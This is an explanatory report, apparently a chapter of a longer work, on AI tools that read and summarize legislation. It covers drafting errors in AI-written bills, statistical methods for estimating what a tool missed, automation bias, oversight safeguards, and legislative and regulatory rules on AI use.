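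Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* reports that drafts cited earlier statutes incorrectly. Some defined "state" as only the 50 states, which would exclude the District of Columbia and tribal nations from a federal program. Wade Ballou, who led the office until 2024, said that AI can't work out whether a sum of money should be a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant.

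The error in the definition of "state" is a provision hidden by accident. A resident of Washington, D.C. could lose a benefit because a model used the everyday meaning of the word in a section that most readers would skip, and the bill's sponsor might not notice either. Politico's sources said that staff who draft with AI no longer learn the subject as deeply, so the people who would normally catch such a mistake may be less able to.

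The office was busy before chatbots arrived. It prepared 30,494 bills in the Congress that ended in January 2025, nearly three times as many as members introduced. It had 78 attorneys in 2025, and 58% of its attorneys have less than ten years' service, according to testimony that Stan cites. Gizmodo reported that requests for legislation rose 72% between 2023 and 2025.

None of these accounts includes a count of the errors or of the bills that had AI help. The claim that AI drafts take longer to fix comes from one anonymous adviser, and some of the extra requests would presumably have come without AI. The examples are still credible because one would expect these errors from a model that fills gaps with ordinary usage. The lawyers caught the errors in these cases, but this took time that the office would otherwise spend on other bills.

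The office's own software, the Comparative Print Suite, is more cautious. It shows how a proposal would change existing law, which would help a reader find an altered definition. Engadget reports that the software returns an error instead of guessing when it can't determine where an edit belongs.

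## How can anyone tell what the model missed?

A reader can check any sentence in a summary against the section it came from, but to find out whether it leaves out anything important, she would have to read the rest of the bill.

Karkehabadi and colleagues tried to detect omissions by changing one fact in the source and measuring whether a language model then assigns the summary a lower probability. In section 40, for example, the exception for homes with fewer than 20 beds might become one for homes with fewer than 30. A summary that mentions the 20 beds should become less probable, while one that leaves out the exception should stay about as probable as before. Given one complete and one incomplete meeting summary, the method identified the incomplete one 76% to 83% of the time, depending on the model. The best method that compared only the texts did so 64% of the time. But part of the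 signal in Karkehabadi and colleagues' method came from wording, and its accuracy fell to about 60% after an adjustment for harmless rephrasing.

Somebody also has to choose the fact in advance, so the method can confirm only omissions that a reader already suspects.

Estimating how many provisions a model missed is easier than identifying them. Ecologists, software engineers and trial lawyers all have methods for estimating how much a search missed, but hidden provisions don't fit the assumptions behind any of these methods well.

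### Planting provisions

An office can test the tool it plans to use as researchers do, by planting provisions in real bills. It then runs the tool exactly as its staff would and counts how many of the planted provisions the tool flags.

Suppose the tool flags 18 of the 20 provisions it should find. Its estimated recall is 90%, but with such a small sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%. If it had flagged 180 of 200, the interval would run from about 85% to 93%. Estimates for each type of provision are less certain because they use fewer examples. If ten of the 20 were edits to existing laws and the tool missed two of them, recall on edits would be 80%, with an interval from 49% to 94%.

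These intervals account only for chance. They assume that the planted provisions are as hard to find as the real ones, and a tester can easily get this wrong in either direction. A planted clause may be too easy to find because its style doesn't match the bill, or too hard because another section already has the same effect and the clause changes nothing.

Fox and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to remove every trace of a fact from clinical notes. Only 71 of their 126 attempts passed a check by other models. Most of the others failed because the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. Someone other than the tester should therefore read each altered bill before the tool does.

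Real mistakes make better test material than invented ones. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a paper mainly about computer-checked mathematics, describes how Briand and colleagues tested methods for estimating how many defects remain in software documents. They took four documents, each of which had originally contained 15 to 29 mistakes, put the mistakes back, and had professionals inspect them. A legislature could run the same kind of test with clauses that once embarrassed it. For example, it could rewrite Section 213 to cover a different subject, so that a model wouldn't recognize it from its training data, and insert it in an old highway bill.

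The planted provisions have to stay secret and change from one test to the next, or a vendor could tune its product to find them. Because the test uses old bills, an office can finish it before the next rushed vote. But a good score on old bills is only indirect evidence of how well the model will do on a new one.

### Sampling what the model did not flag

Staff can check a search of the actual bill by reading part of the text the model did not flag. Lawyers do this in electronic discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side searches its files, sometimes millions of documents, for those it must hand over. They draw a random sample of the documents the software rejected and count the relevant ones.

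Suppose a model leaves 3,000 sections of a very large bill unflagged, and staff read a random 300 of them and find nothing material. If 1% of the unflagged sections were material, the chance of finding none in the sample would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. The staff can therefore be about 95% confident that no more than 1% are material. The upper limit is roughly three divided by the sample size, a shortcut that Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues call the Rule of Three in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*.

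But 1% of 3,000 is 30 sections. If the model had flagged ten real provisions and missed 30, its recall would be 25%. The clean sample is consistent with both that and a recall of 100%.

Ahmadia and colleagues warn lawyers about this confusion. In their example, a search of a million documents selects 100,000, of which 55,000 are relevant. Another 45,000 relevant documents are among the 900,000 rejected. That is only 5% of the rejected documents, but it means the search found only 55% of the relevant ones.

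Sampling is especially weak when the target is rare. If only one buried clause remained among the 3,000 sections, a sample of 300 would have a 10% chance of including it. To have a 95% chance, staff would have to read 2,850 sections. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) concludes that even a sample of 2,400 documents "may identify a major failure, but cannot guarantee success".

Staff can improve their chances of finding a hidden provision by reading all of the text most likely to contain one, such as late insertions and altered definitions, and sampling only the rest. The sample then doesn't represent the whole bill, so they have to calculate the limit for the sampled part separately.

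### Provisions that people throw away

A sample of unflagged text can't reveal a provision that the model flagged and a person then dismissed. For example, a tool might have flagged Section 213, and a tired staffer might have read the heading and decided it was a routine rule about notice.

Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* describes a case like this from a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave. A team of 24 reviewers searched 45,004 documents with software that learned from their decisions. The standard check of the documents the software rejected found nothing relevant, giving a recall of 100%. When an expert judged a random sample of the whole collection, recall was only 64%. The reviewers had wrongly rejected relevant documents, which the check did not sample, and the software had learned from those mistakes.

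ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* uses invented numbers to show how large the gap could become. An estimated recall of 76% falls to 37% once the checkers sample the documents that people had accepted or rejected, as well as those nobody reviewed. Its author, Douglas Forrest, advises plaintiffs, who usually benefit from stricter checks on the other side's searches. But the arithmetic is right, and courts in two large cases, over Uber and insulin prices, have required samples from all three groups.

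The people who read the sample can also make mistakes. In the Redgrave study, after seeing an AI tool's reasons, the expert changed his mind about ten documents he had marked as irrelevant, so by his own later judgment he had missed at least 10 of 83. People who screened medical studies alone missed a median of 5% of the relevant ones, and at worst 58%, according to *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews*. Buried provisions are probably harder to spot, since their authors may have written them to look unimportant. If the staff would recognize only half of the material sections they read, a clean sample of 300 would allow for 60 missed sections instead of 30.

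Ahmadia and colleagues recommend that readers judge the sample without knowing how the search classified each document. For a bill, an office could mix flagged and unflagged sections together. The readers then review each disagreement with the original classification in view and log every change of mind. They would also need the definitions and older laws that each section depends on.

### Comparing two readers

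Two people or tools can search the same bill separately and compare their lists. C. G. J. Petersen devised the underlying method in 1896 to estimate how many fish were migrating into a Danish fjord, and software engineers later used it to estimate how many defects inspectors had missed.

Suppose reader A finds 30 provisions and reader B finds 24, with 18 on both lists, and staff confirm that all of them matter. A found 18 of B's 24, or 75%. If A is just as likely to find a provision that B missed, then A's 30 finds are about 75% of the total, so the total is about 40 (30 × 24 ÷ 18). Together the readers found 36 different provisions (30 + 24 − 18), which leaves about four that neither found.

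Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, show that this simple estimate is often too low. Their corrected formula for the number missed adds one to each reader's separate finds:

(30 − 18 + 1) × (24 − 18 + 1) ÷ 18 ≈ 5

The standard deviation is about 3.6, so the true number could easily be two or eight. In a real case, two researchers searched more than 8,000 papers. One found 177 relevant papers and the other 265, with 171 in common, which suggests that there were about four more that neither found.

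False finds push the estimate up, so somebody has to confirm every item first. Suppose A's 30 provisions were the complete list and the six that only B reported were all mistakes. The formula would still give 40 instead of 30.

If A and B tend to find the same easy provisions, their lists overlap more than chance would produce, and the estimate comes out too low. This matters more for buried provisions. Say the true total is 40 and they again find 30 and 24, but with 22 in common. They have found 32 different provisions and missed eight, but the formula gives a total of about 33, which implies they missed only one.

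The estimate gets worse if neither reader can find some of the provisions. Suppose the bill in the original example had 20 more clauses, for a total of 60, and neither reader found any of the added ones because they were so well hidden. The numbers that go into the formula would stay the same, so it would still estimate about four missed provisions when the true number was 24. Webster and Kemp say the method fails most dramatically when some of what the searchers want is much harder to find than the rest, and buried provisions are hard to find almost by definition.

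Two language models are likely to share blind spots. The models that Arbel and Hoffman asked to fill gaps in contracts made overlapping errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, though the figure may not apply to reading bills. Using more accurate models may not help, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that their errors are more alike. It also found more similar errors among models from the same developer.

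A person and a model would probably make a better pair, as would a model and ordinary comparison software. Even then, the estimate is best read as a minimum. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) treats it that way for a search of 2,000 online betting markets. A keyword search flagged 49 markets and a search by meaning flagged 56, with 30 in common. The formula gives an estimate of about 91 in all, so the two searches together apparently missed about 16. Because they were probably not independent, the paper uses the number only as a sign that something was wrong with the search.

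An office can use the method on a bill in the same way. Shared blind spots would make the formula's estimate of missed provisions too low, so a high estimate is a good reason to keep looking, but a low one is much less informative.

### What false alarms cost

An office also has to measure how often a tool wrongly flags ordinary sections. Suppose a bill has 1,000 sections, five of which contain buried provisions. A tool finds 90% of the buried provisions and wrongly flags 5% of the ordinary sections.

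On average, the model will flag 4.5 of the five buried provisions and about 50 of the 995 ordinary sections. Staff will get about 54 flags, of which four or five will identify buried provisions, a precision of about 8%.

Precision is low mostly because buried provisions are rare. If the same tool searched a bill in which 100 of the 1,000 sections mattered, it would flag 135 sections, 90 of them correctly. In the bill with only five that matter, raising recall to 100% would hardly change the number of flags, but lowering the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would cut it to about 14.

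Checking 54 flags at ten minutes each would take nine hours, while checking all 1,000 sections of the bill would take about 167. But House members had only eight hours with the final text of the 2025 budget bill, so one staffer working alone could not have checked every flag before the vote.

The calculation also assumes that staff recognize the real provisions among the false alarms. If they recognize two in three, the tool and the staff together will catch three of the five, for a recall of 60%. Staff may do worse after 20 false alarms in a row. An office can measure how many they recognize by mixing a few planted provisions into the flags they check, as long as it identifies the planted ones before anyone reports them to a legislator.

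To measure the false-alarm rate, somebody has to run the tool on real bills and judge each flag, because results from an artificial test may not carry over. When Fox and colleagues ran their model judges on 261 notes from commercial products, none of the thresholds set on the planted errors worked as before.

### Do checking aids help people catch more?

*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* describes a prototype that Naghmeh Farzi, Laura Dietz and Dave Lewis built for lawyers. A deposition is sworn testimony that a witness gives before trial, and its transcript often fills hundreds of pages. A model first lists each fact in the transcript, with page and line numbers. A model then compares a summary of the transcript with the list, marks every fact as present, partly present or missing, and checks whether each citation supports its sentence.

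In one example, a summary gives the value of a life insurance policy as $10 million. The cited passage contains the amount but doesn't mention life insurance, so the prototype marks the citation as insufficient. The lawyer can click through to the transcript and decide what to change. If she has two summaries, the prototype shows which facts appear in both, only one, or neither.

This is a good way to deal with omissions, because a missing fact becomes an item on a list that she can check. But a model makes the list, so any fact it overlooks will never show up as missing. Users would also have to narrow the list for a long bill, and Farzi and colleagues would like to let them mark the vital facts.

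They did not test whether lawyers catch more errors with the prototype. They cite a 2021 study in which highlighting the source text increased legal experts' trust and reduced their editing time. Those results would look the same if the experts had been catching fewer errors.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, tested how well people catch errors by asking 162 participants to judge answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three science news articles. About 30% of the answers were deliberately wrong. One group could consult the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw a model's explanation of the answer. The last column of the table is calculated from the published averages.

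| What people could consult | Seconds per correct judgment | Judgments that were right | AI answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 81% |
| A model's explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 40% |

The differences in overall accuracy were too small to be statistically significant, but the people given explanations missed far more of the wrong answers. They were just as confident as the others and had more trust in the AI that produced the answers. The design made this worse, because Irons and colleagues had told the model to justify each answer, right or wrong. An explanation that gave the case for and against the answer might have done less harm.

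The paragraphs saved time without a clear loss of accuracy, so a tool that shows the text of a flagged section is probably safer than one that explains why the section is harmless. But people with the full text did best on answers that drew on several parts of an article, and many buried provisions depend on several parts of a bill.

The participants were members of the public with little at stake, but professionals also miss errors. The epocrates article *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) summarizes a study in which 20 doctors reviewed 18 draft messages to patients, four of which had planted errors or omissions. For each faulty draft, 13 to 15 doctors failed to fix the problem adequately, and 7 to 9 sent it unedited. Three-quarters of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

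Some evidence suggests that people recognize an omission when a tool points it out. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes a tool that learns which sentences in a patient's record doctors tend to include in summaries, using summaries they wrote before language models were common. It then lists the important-looking sentences that an AI summary leaves out. In a review of 25 hospital admissions, its lists contained an average of 5.6 omissions per summary that at least one of two doctors confirmed as meaningful, compared with 3.3 for a system built on language models. This compares two tools, so it doesn't show how many omissions the doctors would have found without help. Official summaries of bills skip small edits to existing laws, so a version that learned from them would probably skip those edits too.

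The Redgrave expert changed his mind ten times and ended up with more relevant documents, but Cameron points out that nobody can tell whether the AI's reasons corrected him or merely persuaded him. The study had no second expert to judge the changes, and it didn't test whether the AI could talk him out of correct decisions.

Planted provisions would avoid this problem because the right answers are known in advance. A legislature could give the same altered bills to two groups of staff, one with the aid and one without. It could then count how many planted provisions each group reports and how many ordinary sections each wrongly objects to.

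## What oversight do such public uses need?

Each safeguard a public body can use with a model catches only some kinds of error. A link to the source text, for example, exposes an invented requirement but not a missing one. The table lists seven common safeguards and what each is good for.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of which text the model saw | Truncated files, outdated versions, missing older laws | Clear cases of the failure, no test of the remedy |
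| Link from every claim to its section | Hallucinations and misreadings | Controlled trials |
| Published prompt and model version | Hidden steering by the operator, unannounced updates | Good evidence that steering works, none on publication |
| Named person who reads the flagged sections | Flags that nobody follows up | Indirect |
| Models from different providers | One model's blind spots, or favor towards its developer | Mixed, because models share many errors |
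| Regular accuracy tests | Error rates that nobody knows | Good for old texts, weaker for new ones |
| Public record of corrections | Errors that stay in circulation | No direct test |

### Disclosures that cost little

Software can automatically write a statement of which text the model was given. For the 2025 budget bill, it might read, "Pages 1 to 1,037 of 1,037, version of 21 May, current text of amended laws not supplied." With a line like this on each result, reviewers at the Department of Veterans Affairs would have known that the model had read only about the first 2,500 words of a contract.

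Publishing the prompt lets outsiders see which instructions shaped a summary. Liu and colleagues published the prompt they used when comparing human and model summaries of European Union legislation. It instructs the model to keep "shall" and "may" distinct and not to present a statement from the preamble as a legal duty. It also forbids comparisons with other laws unless the document itself makes them. A reader who sees this last instruction knows that a summary of an amending law may not explain what the old law said. A published prompt goes out of date if the vendor updates the model, so readers also need to know which model version was used.

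A record of corrections should give the wrong sentence, the corrected one, the section and the date. It is also one of the few ways to learn about omissions after publication, because a reader who knows the subject may notice a missing clause. An empty record is hard to interpret, since the tool may make few errors or few people may check it.

### What links and human reviewers catch

The best evidence on links comes from *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026), which describes a tool for the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. Each year, the court's staff review up to 30,000 requests from debt collectors to win a case because the defendant never responded. They spend about four minutes on each, checking more than a dozen legal requirements. The researchers audited 188 cases that the debt collector had won. In 4% of them, defects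 should have prevented the judgment, and in 32% the debt collector should have had to correct errors first.

The tool uses GPT-4.1 to copy out passages of the case file that bear on a requirement. Software confirms that each passage appears in the file, and the model then writes a recommendation from the confirmed passages alone. In a test, 66 law students reviewed 12 cases each, some with the tool and some without. Students who had the tool judged about 94% of the requirements correctly, compared with 88% for the others, and took 26% less time. They sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation where unaided students had got the answer right, but they caught most of the tool's mistakes.

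According to the published figures, the tool alone was right about 93% of the time, so the students improved on it by only about one percentage point. They also had ten minutes per case instead of the court's four. The tool worked through seven known requirements, so this was a directed search. The trial shows that links help people check what a model has found, but it doesn't test whether they notice a defect that nobody listed.

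In an earlier experiment that Worledge and colleagues cite, 206 law students read legal complaints. Highlighting the important passages cut the time they needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. An office reviewing a bill might therefore do better with a tool that marks passages to read than with one that summarizes the bill.

People who work with automated systems tend to trust them too much, which researchers call automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites studies of older systems, in settings such as aviation, which found that users followed bad advice and overlooked problems the system had not flagged. The second error is the greater danger with hidden provisions. The report adds that the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is, which gives some support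 for naming the person who must read the flagged sections. Naming someone won't help much, though, if that person lacks the time to read them or the authority to object.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews earlier research on what reduces over-reliance. Explanations can make it worse, as they did in the experiment by Irons and colleagues, but they help when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone. A link to section 40 of the Care Homes Act makes a claim about suspensions easy to check, but a reader given a link to a new definition of "resident" still has to find every section that uses the word.

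It also helps to have people decide before they see the machine's recommendation. A legislative aide could look through a bill's contents and late insertions, write down the sections she wants to read, and then open the tool's list. This takes a few minutes and gives her office the two separate lists it needs to estimate how much both the aide and the tool missed.

*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found a similar weakness in models. A false claim from an earlier screening step can change a model judge's verdict even when the judge can inspect the evidence itself. If the first model calls a section routine, the second may agree because of that label. Telling the judge to ignore earlier claims also removed some helpful corrections. A sensible compromise, which the study did not test for bills, would be to have the second model read the text without the first model's comments and then compare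 the results. Using another provider's model should also help, though the overlap in errors on contracts suggests that it would catch only part of what the first one missed.

### Informing, advising and deciding

How much checking a tool needs depends on what happens when it is wrong.

A tool that informs readers, such as a public bill tracker, can spread one mistake to thousands of people, few of whom will check it. The Congressional Research Service has too few staff to check a summary of every bill by hand, so a public tool needs safeguards that work at scale: links to the bill, a statement of which text was summarized, a visible label, a published prompt and a way to report errors. Staff can then check a random sample of summaries, along with every summary of a bill about to reach a vote. The label should also tell readers that a clause missing from the summary may still be in the bill.

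A tool that advises legislators does the most harm when it misses a provision, because nobody can take back a vote. It needs the current text of every law that the bill amends, a standing list of questions, and an open-ended search by a different model. A named staff member should read the flagged sections before the vote. All parties should have the same tool, since the opposition is often the best check on the majority's summary. Shared access also guards against biased framing, because each side can ask its own questions about the same text.

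A tool that triggers decisions can hurt people who never see its output, such as a contractor who loses work or a patient whose lift no longer has a maintenance contract. The agency should test the tool on real cases before using it, and someone who has read the whole document should make the decision and record the reasons. The people affected need notice and a way to object. The tool should do nothing when it can't find the facts, unlike the Veterans Affairs program that flagged the ceiling-lift contract.

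If reviewers come to accept whatever a tool recommends, it can go from advising to deciding without anyone announcing the change. A low rate of reversals doesn't prove that this has happened, since reviewers would also rarely reverse a very accurate tool. An agency can find out by planting a few wrong recommendations in the queue and counting how many the reviewers reject.

### What parliaments require

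Most parliaments have guidance rather than binding rules. The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), which has 183 national parliaments as members, launched guidelines in December 2024 that advise parliaments to start with small AI pilot projects and keep strong human oversight (IPU, 2024). The IPU's *Use cases for AI in parliaments* includes a summary generator and a tool that extracts and highlights legislative text.

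The guidelines urge caution about uses closer to a vote. IPU's *Risks and challenges for parliaments* suggests testing summaries in a separate environment, and urges parliaments to be "extremely cautious about introducing AI into core legislative systems". It also recommends expert validation of outputs, systems that auditors can examine, and rules on disclosing AI use in lawmaking. Under IPU's *Ethical principles*, staff should label AI-assisted documents with the tool and version, and parliaments should store data for audits. Its section on human oversight recommends a feedback channel and a named position or body with the power to withdraw a system that fails the parliament's standards. Each parliament has to write those standards itself, so the guidelines don't specify how many missed clauses are acceptable.

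The leadership of France's National Assembly approved a charter on AI use after a 2025 survey found that 41% of its administrative staff used AI tools, according to IPU's *Transforming Parliaments webinar series* (2026). Staff must verify all AI-assisted work before using it and tell members that they used AI. They may put only public information into cloud-based tools, so they could use these tools to analyze a published bill but not to check a confidential draft.

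In the US House, staff may not use chatbots to finalize legislation, create deepfakes or make personnel decisions, and they may not enter sensitive information such as constituents' details, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. The amendment summary with "Claude responded" in its first line broke none of these rules. Staff who do break them could in theory be fired, fined or imprisoned, but nobody the reporters asked knew of anyone being disciplined in either chamber, and most staff they interviewed didn't know the rules.

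Some offices have stricter policies. Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan lets her staff use AI to improve their work but not to generate final products. She also requires training and makes unannounced spot checks. The House's version of Microsoft Copilot will not criticize a party or politician, which might hinder a staffer who wants to see the strongest case against the other party's bill.

Many state legislatures have no policy at all.

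### What US and European law requires

Federal rules on government AI apply to the executive branch, not to Congress, its research service or a city like San Francisco. The main requirements are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), from the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies. The strictest apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their likely effects in writing and stop using any that fall short. They had until April 2026 to document that they were doing this. Small pilot projects are exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements but must publish a summary of each waiver.

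OMB issued the memo about two weeks after Sahil Lavingia began work at Veterans Affairs. It is unclear whether his program would count as high-impact, a judgment the agency makes itself. A system with a human reviewer can still be high-impact, but only if its output is a principal basis for the decision, and the department maintains that its staff reviewed every contract several times. Cancelling the maintenance of patient lifts plainly affects safety, but cancelling an office internet connection may not.

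Agencies must also publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), however, they need only certify that they use ordinary commercial AI products, without listing each use, unless the use is high-impact. An official who pastes contracts into an approved chatbot might therefore leave no public record of that specific use.

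OMB's later memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), requires agencies to put principles on unbiased AI into their contracts for language models and to give staff a way to report outputs that break them. The memo lapses after two years unless OMB renews it. According to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*, agencies must also ask vendors for scores on tests of accuracy and bias. Those scores are useful only if the tests resemble the agency's task, and general tests rarely involve a 300-page contract.

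The European Union's AI Act has a high-risk category for the administration of justice and democratic processes, which includes systems that help judicial authorities interpret facts and law and systems intended to influence how people vote in elections or referendums. The category almost certainly doesn't cover bill summaries for legislators, because a parliament is not a judicial authority and a vote in the chamber is not an election. It would cover a chatbot that explains a ballot measure to citizens only if somebody intended it to sway their votes, so it would not cover a chatbot with an accidental slant.

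The duties for this category do not apply yet. The EU has postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's briefing *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

The Act's rules on AI-generated text are more relevant. Providers must mark such text so that software can detect it, and Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) gives 2 December 2026 as the deadline for systems that were on the market before August. Anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest must also disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. A publisher could meet the review requirement by checking the sentences in a summary without looking for what the summary left out.

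### Who should test the tools

Several Stanford researchers argue that outsiders can't judge legal AI well because little public information exists about how commonly used tools perform. In *There is no free benchmark*, published in July 2026, Guha, Zhang and colleagues call for public testing like that already done in medicine and software engineering.

In a 2024 academic test, a Thomson Reuters research tool hallucinated on 33% of queries. The company replied that its own tests put the error rate at about 10%. The two sets of questions may have differed in difficulty, but outsiders couldn't tell, because only the academics had published theirs. Another company, Paxton AI, advertised accuracy above 94% on a Stanford test of recognizing when a court had explicitly overruled an earlier case. A simple program that counts words can do this almost perfectly.

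Every group that could run public tests has a weakness. Vendors have the money and skill but gain by choosing easy questions. Law firms know how lawyers use the tools, but they compete with one another and have little reason to share results. Academics are more independent but often lack money and access to commercial products. Journals also expect them to publish their test questions, which developers may then train on. Governments have a duty to the public but usually lack the expertise.

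Guha and colleagues propose arrangements that depend on the budget. With plenty of money, a foundation or federal agency could run the tests itself. Their model is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has tested face recognition software since 1994 and keeps its test images private so that vendors can't tune their products to them. With a smaller budget, a consortium could divide the work, with public bodies choosing the tasks, academics designing the tests and law firms supplying lawyers to grade the answers. With very little money, a funder could pay for a narrow test of tools used by people who can't afford a lawyer.

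This argument about institutions contains no new measurements. Some of its authors have interests of their own, which illustrates the problem. One advises AI companies, another has consulted for Casetext, and Daniel Ho helped build STARA and test it against commercial rivals.

Tools that read bills should be easier to test than tools for law firms, because bills are public and contain no client secrets. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, would be a natural choice to run the tests. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests that the GAO, the Congressional Research Service and the Congressional Budget Office could build and maintain AI tools for overseeing federal agencies. If the Congressional Research Service ran a tool for reading bills, the GAO could test it by planting provisions in old bills, then publish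 the scores but keep the altered bills secret.

In *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Wilson (2026) asked Congress for only $650,000 so that eight of its support agencies could each compare at least two AI products. That total included $100,000 for the research service. Wilson works for the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that trains congressional staff to use AI.

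### Does checking cancel the time saved?

If someone has to check everything a model produces, they may as well read the bill themselves. The drafting lawyers' complaint that AI-written bills take longer to fix than to write supports this view, as does the strict standard at the Congressional Research Service. Wilson reports that the acting head of the Library of Congress, the service's parent body, told a hearing in March 2026 that the service could not tolerate a single hallucination or bad citation. People treat the service's summaries as authoritative, so an error in one would mislead many readers.

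Wilson answers that no AI system can be perfect, and that thousands of bills meanwhile have no summary at all. The comparison also changes if members would otherwise vote without reading the bill. At two minutes a page, the 2025 budget bill would take about 35 hours to read, and members had eight hours with its final version. An aide could check a summary of 40 linked sentences in about an hour. The Los Angeles trial supports this reasoning, since students who checked the tool's quotations still finished faster than those who worked without it.

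That hour covers only a check of the summary's claims, and checking for omissions could still take most of the 35 hours. Even an accurate summary may make a member feel informed and stop asking questions, whereas a member who has read nothing knows that she hasn't. Whether the summary leaves her worse off depends on what she would have done without it. Greene voted for the budget bill without knowing about its moratorium on state AI regulation, so a summary that missed the provision would have left her no worse off. A member who relies on a well-informed colleague or a worried attorney general would lose something if the summary replaced those conversations.

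Partial checking seems worthwhile when a model is used to find sections to read, where a false alarm wastes ten minutes. It is not enough for an official summary or a recommendation to cancel a contract, because the summary's readers and the contractor have no chance to repeat the check.

### Remedies that need no AI

More reading time would help human readers and make the tools more useful. An aide who couldn't check every flagged section overnight might be able to check them all in three days.

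US House rules already give members 72 hours to read a bill, but the majority can waive them, and the final version of the 2025 budget bill still arrived overnight. New York's constitution requires three days unless the governor certifies that an immediate vote is necessary. Governors have used that exception for major laws, including a 2013 gun control act that passed within two days of its introduction. California's rule is harder to avoid. Since 2016 its constitution has required a bill's final text to be online for 72 hours before the vote, except in emergencies. Legislators can still replace a bill's entire contents if they do so at least three days before the vote.

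Time alone doesn't give members the power to act on what they find. House members knew about Section 213 and passed it anyway to end the shutdown. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* similarly argues that tools for overseeing agencies can make oversight easier but can't make legislators want to do it.

Single-subject rules address the bargaining problem more directly, by stopping legislators from attaching a clause to an unrelated bill that has to pass. More than forty state constitutions have one, but the US Constitution doesn't. Courts vary in how strictly they apply these rules, since a broad enough subject can include almost anything. Minnesota has had such a rule since 1857, but its legislature passed a bill of more than 1,400 pages in 2024. In August 2025, more than a year after the vote, a judge struck out one part, a ban on a type of rapid-fire gun trigger, and left the rest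 in force.

A federal single-subject rule might have kept the AI ban out of a bill on taxes and spending. It is less certain whether the rule would have blocked Section 213, because that section concerned senators' data and was part of an act that funds Congress. The rule could also have stopped the House from attaching the repeal of Section 213 to a spending package.
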